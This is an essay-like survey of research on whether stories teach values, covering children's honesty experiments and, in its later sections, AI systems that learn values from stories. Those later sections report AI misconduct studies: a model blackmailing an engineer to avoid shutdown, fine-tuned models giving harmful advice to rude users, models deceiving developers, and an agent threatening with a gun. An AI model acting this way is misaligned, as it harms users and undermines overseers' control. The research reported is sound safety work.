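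Smith and colleagues argue that if storytelling were merely a by-product of cooperation, people would choose their companions for other qualities, such as skill at finding food. But a good storyteller is good company whatever the moral of the story, so Agta families might be just as keen to live beside someone who told Propp's tale of the swindling fool. As a better test, the researchers suggest telling some people a story about cooperation and seeing whether they then share more than others do. Psychologists have run similar experiments with children, mostly about lying.

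### Peeking at a toy

In the best-known experiment, *Can Classic Moral Stories Promote Honesty in Children?* (Lee, Talwar and colleagues, 2014) tested 268 children aged three to seven in two Canadian cities. Each child sat facing away from a table and guessed what toys were on it from the sounds they made. The first two were easy to identify, such as a duck that quacked. The experimenter then put out a third toy, played music that gave no clue to what it was, told the child not to peek and left the room for a minute. A hidden camera showed that 198 of the children, about three in four, peeked.

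The experimenter came back, covered the toy and read the child one of four stories. Pinocchio's nose grows whenever he lies. The boy who cried wolf raises so many false alarms that nobody comes when a wolf does arrive, and it eats him and his sheep. The young George Washington admits to cutting down a cherry tree, and his father praises him for telling the truth. The fourth story, "The Tortoise and the Hare", is not about lying and served as a comparison. (Of the three stories about honesty, only "The Boy Who Cried Wolf" is a traditional fable. Pinocchio comes from a nineteenth-century novel, and an early biographer of Washington invented the cherry tree story.) The experimenter then asked whether it was OK to tell lies, urged the child to be like George, or not to be like Pinocchio or the shepherd boy, depending on the story, and asked whether the child had peeked.

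The researchers expected all three moral stories to reduce lying, but only George Washington's did. About half of the children who had peeked admitted it after hearing his story, compared with about 30 per cent after the tortoise story. Lee and colleagues put the fall in lying at about 18 per cent and call it modest. They also write that the children who heard the Washington story were "more than three times less likely to lie", but this misdescribes their statistic, which compares odds.

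Lee and colleagues then changed the ending and read the new version to another 60 children. This time George lies about the tree. His father finds out, takes away his axe and tells him how disappointed he is. Children who heard this version were not clearly more honest than those who heard about the tortoise. They concluded that praising honesty works better than warning against lies.

However, the new version drops George's confession as well as his father's reward for it. A child who has just peeked has something to confess, as George does, and only the original shows him confessing. His example may have influenced the children as much as the reward did. To separate the two, the researchers would have needed a version in which George confesses and his father either ignores it or punishes him. They also compared each version with the tortoise story, but did not compare the two versions directly.

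### The same experiment in other countries

Later studies repeated the experiment with different children and different stories. Butean (2020), in *Deception and attitudes toward deception*, replaced George Washington with a prince for Romanian preschoolers. In Turkey, Aydin (2024), in *Do Stories About Lying and Honesty Reduce Lie-Telling Behaviors in Children?*, told the stories before the guessing game instead of after it. Sai, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Stories Can Promote Honesty in Chinese Young Children*, used stories about famous Chinese men. In one, Guo Moruo admits to picking his uncle's flowers and his uncle praises him. In another, Sima Guang lies to his father about a way of peeling walnuts and is punished. Liang, Wang and Zhou (2025), in *The Influence of Different Types of Moral Stories on Honest Behaviour*, kept the American story but tested older Chinese children.

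| Study | Children | Honest with no moral story | Honest after a story of rewarded honesty | Honest after a story of punished lying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | Canada, ages 3–7 | About 30% | About 50% | No clear change |
| Butean | Romania, ages 3–6 | About half in all groups together | No clear change | No clear change |
| Aydin | Turkey, ages 4–5 | 38% | 50% (could be chance) | 72% after "Pinocchio", 56% after "The Boy Who Cried Wolf" (could be chance) |
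| Sai and colleagues | China, ages 5–6 | 8% | 36% | 14% (could be chance) |
| Liang and colleagues | China, ages 7–11 | 43% | 79% | 60% after the altered cherry-tree story (could be chance) |

Stories of rewarded honesty had a clear effect in three of the five studies. Stories of punished lying had a clear effect only in Turkey, and only with "Pinocchio". Unlike Lee and colleagues, Sai and colleagues compared the two kinds of story directly. They found that children were more likely to confess after a story of rewarded honesty (13 of 36) than after one of punished lying (5 of 36).

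The highest figure in the table is the least trustworthy. Liang and colleagues counted children who never peeked as honest, along with those who peeked and admitted it. But the children heard the story after their chance to peek, so it can't have affected whether they did. If fewer children in the George Washington group happened to peek, that group would look more honest even if the story had no effect. The same study found no effect at age 11, but that result means little, because seven out of eight children of that age were honest without a moral story.

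Aydin's result could also reflect less peeking. He sorted all 176 children into truth-tellers and liars without reporting how many had looked at the toy. Since they heard the stories first, "Pinocchio" may have stopped some of them from turning round, so they had nothing to lie about. Aydin's own explanation is that a growing nose is easy for a four-year-old to picture, and that Turkish parents and teachers often mention Pinocchio when they talk about lying.

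In another part of Butean's thesis, 78 per cent of 59 Romanian parents said they had told their child that lying would make the child's nose grow, as Pinocchio's does. It was the most common lie they admitted to telling.

Sai and colleagues suggest that stories of punished liars fail because a child who has already broken a rule is afraid of getting into trouble for admitting it. Hearing that George's father was pleased might make confession seem safer in a way that hearing about liars who suffer does not. Butean's interviews partly support this. She asked children what a mother would do if a child spilled water on the carpet and owned up. Three-quarters expected something unpleasant, usually a punishment, although most parents thought their child would expect praise or at least no punishment. But the children's answers were unrelated to whether they had lied about the toy. If fear of punishment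 were the main reason for lying, the children who expected it should have lied more, though one question about a carpet may be too crude to detect such a link.

Findings also differ on whether a story works without prompting from an adult. Lee and colleagues told children to be like George. Ding, Cheng and colleagues (2024) tested that instruction on 383 children aged three to six in *An assessment of when moral stories promote children's honesty*, and found that stories about rewarded honesty worked only on young children who had received it. Yet Sai and colleagues got their result without it. In a second study, their experimenter told some children that she would be happy if they told the truth. Of those who had peeked, 14 per cent confessed after hearing this request alone, compared with 37 per cent when she first told them the story about the flowers. For these children, the story seems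 to have encouraged confession more than the request alone did.

### Raccoons, rats and people

Apart from the giant, all the characters in the Agta elders' stories are animals or heavenly bodies, and many well-known tricksters, such as Coyote and Brer Rabbit, are animals too. Some experiments suggest that young children learn less from such characters than from people.

Nicole Larsen, Kang Lee and Patricia Ganea, at the University of Toronto, tested this with a story about sharing. According to Blad (2017), in *Reading & Literacy Report Roundup*, they read to 96 children aged four to six. One group heard the story with human characters, another heard it with humanlike animals, and a third heard a book about seeds instead. Before the reading and again after it, each child chose ten stickers and could give some to another child.

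Children gave more than before if they had heard about people, and less if they had heard about animals. Giving also fell among children who heard about seeds, according to Pacific Standard's *Anthropomorphized Animals Fail to Teach Altruism*, so the drop doesn't show that the animals made children selfish. Children seem to have been less willing to give a second time, and only hearing about people offset this.

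Most of the children didn't think the animals were like people. Those who did shared more after the animal story, according to the University of Toronto's *Choosing Dora over Franklin*. This fits the idea that children apply a story to themselves only if they see themselves in the hero. A simpler explanation is that they follow stories about people better. *Storybook Characters' Influence on Story Comprehension*, a study of 108 preschoolers, found that children understood a story better when its characters were human than when they were animals with names such as "fox", even though the children liked the animals more.

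Xiao Pan Ding and colleagues in Singapore tested versions of the story of George Washington and the cherry tree in which the main character was a boy, an elephant or a rat. *Can classic moral stories with anthropomorphized animal characters promote children’s honesty?* (2025), a summary from the National University of Singapore, reports that the boy's confession made three- and four-year-olds more honest. The rat, an animal these children disliked, was significantly less effective than the boy. None of the versions had any effect at ages five and six.

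These results make it risky to assume that a rewarded character teaches the same lesson regardless of who the character is. They are less of a guide to what Agta children learn from the monkey and the giant. Nobody has tried the sticker experiment in an Agta camp, where children may hear the elders' stories many times from people they know. The children in the experiments heard a picture book once, from a stranger.

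### How much the ending matters

Stories about punishment may be more effective when the subject is sharing. *The effectiveness of social-themed picture book reading in promoting children’s prosocial behavior*, a 2025 study, cites an experiment in which children gave away more candy after hearing about either a character who was rewarded for sharing or one who suffered for refusing.

One possible reason is timing. A child with a bag of candy hasn't done anything wrong yet and can still avoid the character's fate, whereas a child who has already peeked can't undo it. The Turkish children who heard "Pinocchio" before the guessing game could also still behave well. If so, a tale about a punished wrongdoer could help prevent an offence but do little to prompt a confession. Researchers could test this by telling half of the children the story before they have a chance to peek and the other half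 afterwards.

Children have to see what a story's ending is about before it can teach them anything general. The psychologist Darcia Narvaez and her colleagues found that even third-graders, aged about eight or nine, had trouble identifying the moral theme of a story. According to *The Role of Book Features in Young Children's Transfer of Information*, a 2018 review, children often chose an answer that resembled the story on the surface. A child might take "The Boy Who Cried Wolf" to be about looking after sheep. This difficulty helps explain why the Nso parent asks for the lesson, and why telling children to be like George sometimes makes a difference.

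Children can also take in a story about a norm without changing their behaviour. In *Can Reading Personalized Storybooks to Children Increase Their Prosocial Behavior?*, Kruse, Faller and Read (2020) found that children retold stories about sharing in more detail than a story on another subject. But they shared no more after a personalised version of the sharing story than after the unrelated one.

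A plot's rewards are therefore only a weak predictor of what young listeners do. After a story in which a child is praised for confessing, somewhat more children may confess a few minutes later, though this did not happen in Romania. After a story in which a liar is punished, there is little basis for predicting any change in confessions. Lee and colleagues and Sai and colleagues both note that they measured only the immediate effect. A parent who tells the tortoise story every month and praises honesty in between might have a much larger effect, though it might come entirely from the praise.

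These experiments also leave out tales in which the liar wins, which are the ones that make the question difficult. The closest is the comparison story in Singapore, in which George cuts down the tree and doesn't confess. According to Sai and colleagues, children aged five and six who heard it still confessed at a high rate. That is slightly reassuring, but the story doesn't reward George's silence the way "Puss in Boots" rewards lying. To learn whether "Puss in Boots" makes children readier to lie, researchers would have to read it to them and then leave them alone with the toy.

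## Quixote and later programs that extract values from stories

In 2016, Mark Riedl and Brent Harrison, computer scientists at the Georgia Institute of Technology, proposed that machines could learn human values from stories. In *Using stories to teach human values to artificial agents*, they argued that a culture's stories were a good source because people put values into them without explicitly stating them.

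Riedl (2016) argued in *Computational Narrative Intelligence* that humanity has no user manual but does have its collected fiction, including fables and the tale of George Washington and the cherry tree. He thought that even stories meant only to entertain show protagonists acting out their culture's values. Harrison told WABE, in *Ga. Tech Scientists, Don Quixote Teach Robots Human Values*, that people would need far too long to show a machine enough good behavior directly, whereas stories are plentiful.

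### How Quixote works

They named their system Quixote, after the Cervantes hero who reads stories about knights and starts behaving like one. (It is an odd name for a safety project, since his reading leads him to attack windmills.) The full procedure has five steps:

1. Paid volunteers on the internet each write a short account of the same task in simple sentences, with one verb per sentence.
2. Software groups sentences with similar meanings into events, and discards any sentence that fits no group.
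3. It compares the accounts to work out which events have to come before others and which never occur in the same story. The result is a plot graph.
4. It turns the graph into a branching tree of every story the graph allows.
5. An agent, meaning a program that acts in a simulated world, tries out actions. It earns points when it reaches the next event on a branch and loses a point for anything else. After many thousands of attempts, it settles on the actions that earn the most.

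An earlier Georgia Tech program, Scheherazade, already did the grouping and ordering. According to DARPA's *sociocultural training*, it can handle any topic whose main events people broadly agree on. The tree tracks how far along the agent is in the story. Without it, an agent that earned points for entering a bank could keep earning them by walking in and out.

The best-known test comes from *Towards Learning From Stories* (Harrison and Riedl, 2016). An agent in a small grid with a house, a bank, a doctor's office, a clinic and a pharmacy has to bring home a drug, preferably a strong one that requires a prescription. It can withdraw money and pay, or it can steal. An agent that earns points only for getting the strong drug home will steal it, because that takes the fewest steps.

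The plot graph for this task allowed 213 stories. Each event was worth 10 points multiplied by the share of stories that included it, so an event in half of them earned 5. After 200,000 practice runs, the agent never stole. It went to the clinic for a prescription, withdrew money, bought the strong drug and went home. If the clinic visit failed, as it did a quarter of the time, the agent tried the doctor. If that failed too, it bought the weak drug, which needs no prescription.

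But Harrison and Riedl wrote this plot graph by hand, and it didn't include theft. The test shows that points for following a script can outweigh a tempting shortcut, but not that the rule against stealing came from stories.

*A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2017) raised a different objection, that stories may leave out too much detail to teach something as complicated as driving. Quixote partly allows for this because the agent works out the steps between events by trial and error, so a story doesn't have to explain how to cross the grid to the bank. But many of a driver's important decisions come between the events that a story would mention.

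### A bank robber in the training data

In a second test, Quixote did learn from real stories, and the main character was a criminal. In *Learning From Stories*, Harrison and Riedl (2016) used 60 accounts of how people thought a bank robbery would go, with John as the robber and Sally as the teller. In their printed example, John shows Sally his gun, takes the money and leaves, and the police catch him.

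When Harrison and Riedl first ran the simulation without stories and rewarded John for leaving with the money, he walked in, opened the cash register, took the cash and left. They counted this as a failure because nobody in the stories robs a bank without dealing with the teller or the police. When they used the stories, John earned points for every action that moved the plot along. In one version, the software matched too many story events to the same action, so he earned points for showing Sally his gun over and over.

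The robber trained on stories was therefore more menacing than the one trained only to get the money. That was reasonable for Harrison and Riedl, who wanted to create believable characters for video games. But it shows that Quixote treats whatever happens in the stories it is given as acceptable. The system controls all the characters, and an arrest is another event that can earn points. John's conviction at the end of a story does not reduce the points for the robbery.

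A later system, *Story Shaping* (2023), depends on its examples in a similar way. Its agent rewards itself for matching an example story, so that it learns how people do a task as well as whether the task is finished. If the example is an armed robbery, the agent learns to use a gun as part of the task.

### The Master Thief by the same rules

The pharmacy rules work just as well on "The Master Thief". Suppose twenty people describe, roughly as the Grimms do, how the thief gets the count's horse. The shares below are invented, but the points follow the formula from the pharmacy test.

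| Act | Share of stories | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Accept the count's challenge | 100% | 10 |
| Dress as an old woman | 80% | 8 |
| Give the guards drugged wine | 100% | 10 |
| Take the horse while they sleep | 100% | 10 |
| Bring it to the count | 90% | 9 |
| Refuse the challenge | 0% | −1 |
| Offer to buy the horse | 0% | −1 |
| Warn the guards | 0% | −1 |

The agent would earn 47 points for the theft, minus a point for each step in between, and would lose a point for offering to pay, which isn't in the tale's graph. In the pharmacy it learned to pay because that graph included paying and not stealing. Changing the tale's ending so that the count hangs the thief would make little difference, since the agent would still earn 18 points for the disguise and the drugged wine.

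"The Kind and the Unkind Girls" would also be a problem, even though its moral is much clearer. One girl takes the bread out of the oven and the other leaves it there, so the graph would include both acts as alternatives. Both girls appear in every telling, so neither act would be worth more than the other, and somebody would have to specify which girl the system should copy.

Georgia Tech's *Using Stories to Teach Human Values to Artificial Agents* (2016) describes Quixote as rewarding an agent for acting like the protagonist rather than the antagonist. This rule would work for the tale of the two girls, as long as someone identified the protagonist, but it makes the thief a model to follow.

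The other assumption is that the stories describe ordinary conduct. Riedl pointed out that stories interesting enough to tell are outliers, so an account of a bank robbery includes whatever made that robbery unusual and skips what all robberies have in common. He therefore asked people to write typical stories for the purpose. The same problem is a serious difficulty for the larger proposal, since folktales have survived because people found them worth repeating. Quixote's success with typical stories, such as one about a man queuing at a pharmacy, is weak evidence about what it would learn from folktales.

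### Riedl's answers

Interviewers raised versions of this worry with Riedl at the time. In Science Friday's *Storytelling Teaches Robots Right and Wrong* (2016), he replied that antiheroes are a small minority of what a society writes. He said machine learning picks up the most common patterns, which tend to reflect what people cherish. He added that villains get what they deserve, so a machine could in theory learn that some behavior ends badly.

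Riedl also opposed leaving out antiheroes. In *If We Don't Want AI to Be Evil*, a Vice reporter brought up Robin Hood, a criminal who is also the good guy. Riedl answered that anyone who selects the stories is claiming to know better than the whole of society what is right, and that more examples make it easier to find average behavior. The bioethicist Jonathan Moreno told the same reporter that he saw no way to avoid filtering. Moreno seems to be right, since Riedl and Harrison were already filtering when they chose the task and asked for plain accounts of it.

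The appeal to numbers is fairly persuasive for everyday manners. Even stories about thieves are full of people who greet each other, knock on doors and pay for dinner, so a program given a whole library would process far more examples of paying than of robbing. The appeal is much less persuasive for deception. In Michalopoulos and Xue's worldwide count of folklore motifs, tricksters who behaved antisocially succeeded slightly more often than they failed. Even when they were punished, Quixote as built would have ignored the punishment.

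Averaging also discards the conditions under which people approve of an act. If people approve of tricking an ogre and disapprove of tricking a neighbour, the average is mild approval of trickery in general, which none of them holds. A system would have to track who is being tricked and learn the two cases separately.

Vice quotes Riedl and Harrison's warning that, even with their method, extreme circumstances might produce "psychotic-appearing behavior". The World Economic Forum's *Worried about killer robots?* (2016) quotes their admission that preventing all harm to people may be impossible. Riedl told Science Friday that giving a machine a whole culture's fiction was a long-term vision, and that for now the stories were closer to procedures for catching a plane or buying groceries.

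### Goofus and Gallant

The same researchers next used "Goofus and Gallant", a comic strip in an American children's magazine about two boys in the same situations. Gallant is considerate and Goofus is not, so readers can easily tell which boy the writers approve of. The plot is the same as in "The Kind and the Unkind Girls", but without the reward of gold and the punishment of pitch.

In *Learning Norms from Stories*, Al Nahian, Frazier and colleagues (2020) trained several models to classify descriptions from the comic strip *Goofus and Gallant* as normative or not, depending on which boy's behavior they matched. They then tested the models on two unrelated tasks with little or no extra training. They wanted to give an agent a rough sense of acceptable conduct before it learned anything else.

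A model trained on the Goofus and Gallant strip handles the thief much better than Quixote does. It would probably classify drugging the guards as something Goofus would do, no matter how the story ended, because the labels it learned from record what the writers endorse, while Quixote has only the sequence of events.

Folktales don't come with such labels. The strip exists to teach manners, so learning manners from it is weak evidence that stories in general contain a culture's values. The labels are also binary. Lying to a giant who wants to eat your friends and lying to your mother about a broken vase could both be labeled as Goofus's behavior, though the Agta elders who tell "The monkey and the giant" would probably judge them differently.

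The group acknowledged the second limit in a follow-up. Al Nahian, Frazier and colleagues (2022) wrote that earlier work had treated values as simply good or bad, so they added moral principles to the labels and trained models to predict which one applied. The group's later paper, *The Goofus & Gallant Story Corpus for Practical Value Alignment* (Al Nahian, Tasrin and colleagues, 2025), offers the strip to other researchers as a data set. A principle is more informative than a good-or-bad label, but somebody still has to read each scene and decide which principle it illustrates.

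### Asking a language model for the moral

Researchers can now ask a language model what a story teaches without using labels. Wu and Piper (2026), in *Lessons Without Borders?*, compared the models' answers with those of people in 14 countries.

Wu and Piper took the Wikipedia plot summary of one novel from each of 14 countries and used translation software to put each summary into all 14 languages. Three people per language each wrote a moral for every story, for a total of 588 morals. Wu and Piper then asked seven models for morals, telling each model to answer as a native speaker from the relevant country. The two strongest models were GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which are well behind the best models of late 2026.

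Software scored how close pairs of morals were in meaning. Morals that readers from different language groups gave for the same story scored 0.42 on average. Those from readers in the same group scored only 0.011 higher, a difference that could be chance. So readers disagreed about the lesson almost as much within language groups as between them. With three readers per group, the study could easily miss a larger cultural effect, but the result casts some doubt on whether a culture's values can be inferred from a plot.

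The two strong models were closer to the average person than people were to each other. They also varied much less across languages. For one story, 12 of GPT-4o's 14 morals included the word "justice", and so did 7 of Gemini's.

Some of the morals that Wu and Piper print, translated into English, show the difference in flavour:

| Novel from | A person wrote that | GPT-4o's moral | Gemini's moral |
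|---|---|---|---|
| Korea | Fate always finds you | Self-sacrifice can bring great love | People must make sacrifices for others |
| Egypt | Life gets its meaning from one's passions | Seeking truth and inner freedom takes courage | Truth is worth seeking |

Wu and Piper chose these as examples of morals that closely resembled another from the same source, so they are not a random sample. Still, the person's moral for the Korean novel is a remark about how life goes rather than advice.

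They also used the two models to label the morals by Schwartz's ten basic values. With GPT-4o as the judge, 36 per cent of the human morals expressed none of the ten, compared with under 3 per cent of the models' morals. With Gemini as the judge, the figures were about 5 per cent and 0.1 per cent. The judges disagree too much about the human morals for either judge's figure for them to be reliable, and both may recognise values more easily in prose like their own. But both judges' labels showed that the models favoured common values, such as security and benevolence, and made less use of rarer ones, such as power, achievement and pleasure.

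There are two reasons to be careful about calling the models narrow. First, Wu and Piper replaced about 12 per cent of the human morals because they looked too much like a model's work. This may make people seem less like models than they are, although the main similarity results held when the researchers put the discarded morals back. Second, the study compares one model with hundreds of people. A single person who wrote 14 morals for the same story, pretending each time to come from a different country, would probably repeat herself too. The sameness still matters in practice because a great many people may consult the same model, and no single reader interprets stories for that many people.

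In a survey with more than 2,100 choices between pairs of morals, people preferred GPT-4o's morals to every kind of human moral they saw. They also slightly preferred morals by people from their own country to those by foreigners. People may have preferred GPT-4o's morals because a polished sentence about justice is hard to object to, which may also be why researchers can learn so little from one about a particular story.

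On this evidence, the models gave more conventional and less varied lessons than people did. Newer models may differ, and the result may not hold for folktales, since all 14 stories were novels.

### From a proverb back to a story

Alshaalan, Albaker and colleagues (2026) reversed the task in *Same Lesson, Different Story*. They had four small open models write stories around each proverb, once from its original wording and once from a translation. The study used 414 proverbs and 15 languages, and the models wrote about 13,000 stories.

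The paired stories stayed close in meaning and different models wrote similar stories, according to software that gave similarity scores between 0.78 and 0.88. The plots still differed a good deal. For "More haste, less speed", one story had somebody rush to a job interview and fail, while the other had a café worker stay calm and succeed. For an Arabic proverb about a caravan that moves on while dogs bark, one story was about a desert journey and the other was about a romance writer who ignores distractions.

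Among the 500 pairs that Alshaalan and colleagues examined most closely, 96 per cent changed who does what and 69 per cent changed who has power. These figures are a poor guide to the typical pair, because the researchers had picked pairs that combined similar meaning with changed roles. Two stories written from the same prompt would also have different characters. A better-supported result is that characters who were acted on had lower power scores, on average, in the stories from translated proverbs, while characters who acted scored about the same.

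The comparisons used no human readers, so "same lesson" means only that the software gave two texts a high score. Two stories with the same moral may still affect listeners differently. The hasty applicant is punished, while the one who waits calmly is rewarded. In several of the experiments with children, a story of rewarded honesty led to more confessions, but a story of punished lying had no clear effect.

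The stories for "Ignorance is bliss" were even odder. In one, an entrepreneur discovers hidden risks in an AI system, and in the other, an artist learns new techniques. As Alshaalan and colleagues describe them, both plots seem to recommend knowledge, though the proverb says people are happier without it. If so, the models replaced a cynical saying with a respectable one. This is only one proverb, but the result fits the preference for safe values that Wu and Piper found.

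### What one line leaves out

Suppose a program gave the moral of "Puss in Boots" as "Cleverness and loyalty can overcome poverty". Few readers would call that wrong, and it is close to the first of Perrault's own morals. But it leaves out the cat's methods, which include lying to a king, threatening farm workers and eating the ogre who owns the land. A machine could learn these methods from the plot, but neither the plot nor the moral alone would be enough for it to tell whether anybody approved of them.

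A single line also can't capture the different lessons that readers draw from the same story. Wu and Piper give the fable of the ant and the grasshopper, in which a hard-working ant refuses to feed a hungry grasshopper. One reader may approve of the ant and conclude that hard work pays, while another may not approve and conclude that those who have food should share it. A program that prints only the more common answer favors one reading without showing that readers disagree.

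A researcher who asks for "the moral" also assumes that the story has one. The person who wrote "Fate always finds you" offered an observation instead of a lesson, and the teller of the Russian thief's story may have wanted only a laugh. A program will nearly always supply a lesson if asked.

It would be more useful to ask separately who deceives whom, what each gains or loses, which lessons different readers might draw, and how common each lesson is. Wu and Piper's method suggests this approach, since they compared the models with a range of human answers rather than a single correct one. For the Nso tale of the tortoise, the lessons listed could include both the parent's lesson about lying and one from a teller who sides with the tortoise.

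## Language models trained on stories

*MORABLES* (Marcuzzo, Zangari and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language models can identify a fable's moral, which a model could do without ever acting on it. The paper collects 709 fables, most of them Western, and asks models to pick each one's original moral from five options. In one fable, a wolf with a bone stuck in his throat promises a crane a reward for pulling it out. She does, and he tells her that getting her head back is reward enough. The correct answer is "Expect no reward for serving the wicked", which is advice for the crane. The wolf breaks his promise and ends up better off, and picking this answer doesn't show whether a model would keep a promise.

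Large models did well on the basic task, but even the best contradicted their answers in about a fifth of cases when Marcuzzo and colleagues reworded the question. The researchers also replaced morals that reflected outdated values, which makes the tradition look a little more agreeable than it was.

To find out whether a model has adopted a norm from stories, researchers have to expose it to the stories and then test it on something else. Several teams have done this since 2025 by training models on stories or putting stories in the prompt, the text a model processes before it answers.

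### From predicting text to playing an assistant

Language models first learn to predict what comes next in a huge amount of text. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue that predicting a story well requires some model of its characters. Their example is a story that an Anthropic model continued at this stage. Linda wants her former colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself, and he writes her a lukewarm reference. To continue the story sensibly, the model needed some representation of what David wanted and what Linda didn't know.

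Developers make an assistant from such a model by giving it a text laid out as a conversation between a user and an assistant and having it write the assistant's lines. Further training encourages helpful, accurate lines and discourages harmful ones. According to Marks and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude, the model still works rather like an author. It has learned to simulate many characters, or personas, and the later training selects and refines one of them. They call this view the persona selection model and are unsure how much of an assistant's behavior it explains.

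This view helps explain some odd results. When researchers trained a model to put security holes in code, it also began to express a wish to harm people. The two behaviors have little in common except that a person who would do one is more likely to do the other. The model did not express such wishes when the training prompts openly asked for insecure code. Anthropic's *The persona selection model* compares this to the difference between a child who learns to bully and one who learns to play a bully in a school play.

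Stories could shape the assistant because they supply many of the characters it draws on. Roland and So (2026) note in *Generative AI & Fictionality* that the most popular training collections have included large numbers of novels since the first GPT model. The tales of Perrault and the Grimms are out of copyright and easy to find online, so most large models have almost certainly trained on them, along with essays about them and parodies.

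The school play comparison suggests that stories about liars should do little harm, since writing a villain on request shows only that a model can write villains. A 2026 experiment came close to testing this, and its result was less reassuring.

### Copying the helpful character

In *Story Imprinting* (2026), researchers connected with the group Truthful AI fine-tuned two models, GPT-4.1 and Kimi-K2.6, meaning that they trained them further on a smaller, chosen set of texts. These texts were thousands of short stories about people giving each other advice, and none mentioned an AI. In a few, a friendly adviser started giving subtly harmful advice after the other person insulted him. The researchers then tested the models in ordinary conversations about medicine, money, home safety and other subjects that the stories had not covered in the same form.

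After training on 100 such stories among 6,000, GPT-4.1 gave harmful advice in 16 per cent of the conversations in which the user turned rude and in none of those in which the user stayed polite. After training on 6,000 harmless stories, it gave harmful advice to rude users in 0.9 per cent of conversations. Kimi-K2.6 showed the same pattern less clearly, because even before the training it sometimes took back good advice after an insult, apparently to placate the user.

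In each training example, a user asked for a story and the assistant supplied one. The assistant still picked up the characters' habit. The researchers call this story imprinting, and they think it complicates the persona selection model, because a story about two people in a kitchen provides little evidence about what kind of character the assistant is.

The researchers next tested which characters influence the assistant most. They gave helpful characters one harmless quirk, such as talking about bees when somebody tells them not to do something, and gave dismissive characters another, such as talking about crows. After training on both, the assistant showed the helpful characters' quirk in about 50 per cent of conversations and the dismissive characters' quirk in about 10 per cent. When the researchers instructed the model to be dismissive, the dismissive characters' quirk became the more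 common one. The model had evidently learned both quirks and showed the one that belonged to the character it was playing.

Resemblance involved more than manners. The researchers wrote a set of stories in which the advisers differed only in the university named on their mugs and sweatshirts. The assistant picked up the quirk of advisers from places such as Yale about 50 per cent of the time, and the quirk of those from less prestigious universities about 22 per cent of the time. The stories also affected the model's opinions. When the advisers from prestigious universities argued for putting future generations first and the others argued for people alive today, the model favoured future generations in 55 per cent of its free-form answers. When the researchers swapped the arguments, it did so in 21 per cent.

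Another experiment makes it unlikely that the models had simply learned to repeat certain words in certain places. The adviser in this experiment always gave good help with spreadsheets and never expressed an opinion about them, but the narration described eager or reluctant body language. The researchers then had the assistant choose between a spreadsheet task and one that involved comforting somebody.

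| Stories used for training | Chose the spreadsheet task | Chose a logic puzzle over finding something comforting to read or watch |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser seems to like spreadsheets | 66% | 61% |
| No sign either way | 43% | 36% |
| Adviser seems to dislike spreadsheets | 16% | 32% |

The stories never mentioned logic puzzles, so the model had learned something broader than a view on spreadsheets. This is relevant to the distinction between what a tale depicts and what its teller endorses. A model has no access to Yellowman's laughter, but a written tale may contain smaller signs of approval, such as a cat who clearly enjoys lying, and these results suggest that such signs could have an effect. That is an inference, since the body language in the stories belonged to a character and showed how he felt about a chore, not how a narrator felt about a lie.

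The stories are 500 to 1,000 words long and, as the researchers acknowledge, have no clear plot. Unlike a folktale character, the harmful adviser therefore has little chance to gain or suffer from what he does. Simple habits survived when the researchers mixed the stories with ordinary chat, but the preference for helpful characters became much weaker in a model trained on a mix closer to a normal collection of text.

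### Stories about admirable machines

Developers have also used stories deliberately to improve an assistant's conduct. Anthropic had found that its Claude 4 models and other companies' models sometimes resorted to blackmail in a fictional test. In one version, the AI learns from emails that an engineer is about to shut it down and that he is having an affair. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) suspected that Claude's training had prepared it for conversation but not for acting on its own. They thought that in an unfamiliar situation the model treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and continued it as science fiction. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which fits that explanation.

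The remedy was more fiction, along with documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's written account of the character and values it wants Claude to have. The stories showed AIs behaving admirably, often in difficult but ordinary conversations with users, and were not specifically about blackmail. Training on the best mixture of documents and stories cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent. The stories account for only part of this drop. When Kutasov and colleagues compared mixtures with and without about 12,000 stories, adding them reduced blackmail and similar misconduct by a factor of 1.3 to 3.

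Kutasov and colleagues wrote the stories so that the narrator explains the character's reasons and feelings. They had found that explaining reasons also helped when they trained a model on examples of an AI resisting temptation. About 10,000 examples in which the AI simply refused lowered misconduct only from 22 to 15 per cent, although they closely resembled the test. Examples in which the AI also explained its ethical reasons lowered it to about 3 per cent. A much smaller set of conversations, in which the AI advised users about their own moral dilemmas, lowered it equally far.

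Those examples were conversations, so they don't prove that a story needs to give reasons for what its characters do. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't know what makes the stories work, and that any stories about kind, ethical AIs might be enough. If reasons do matter in stories, folktales are at a disadvantage. The girl in "Mother Holle" takes the bread out of the oven because the bread asks her to, and the Grimms give no other reason. A model trained on such tales might learn as little from them as from the plain refusals, though the researchers didn't test this.

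Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, started earlier in the process, training several small models from scratch on the same web text and changing only what it contained about AI. Two of the models got about 1 per cent extra text, made up of machine-written documents about AIs that behaved well or badly, including news articles, textbook chapters and science fiction. The researchers then gave each model thousands of situations in which to choose between a responsible action and a harmful one, such as deceiving its developers.

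| Training text | Harmful choices, on situations covered in the extra documents | Harmful choices, on other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

Good examples helped far more than bad ones hurt, and the damage from bad ones did not extend to the other situations. The benefit of good examples lasted after all the models had gone through the same assistant training. With instructions to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model with good examples chose harmful actions 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the model trained on ordinary text and given the same instructions.

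Most of these focused documents were short, dense accounts of what an AI did and why. Tice and colleagues also tried text much closer to ordinary fiction, which is the part of their work most relevant to folktales. They rewrote public-domain stories to include a good AI, giving Huckleberry Finn, for example, a cheerful and steadfast AI companion. They also generated nearly 29,000 long stories about a virtuous being with an invented label. They call the outcome "negative results" because neither collection was nearly as effective as the focused documents.

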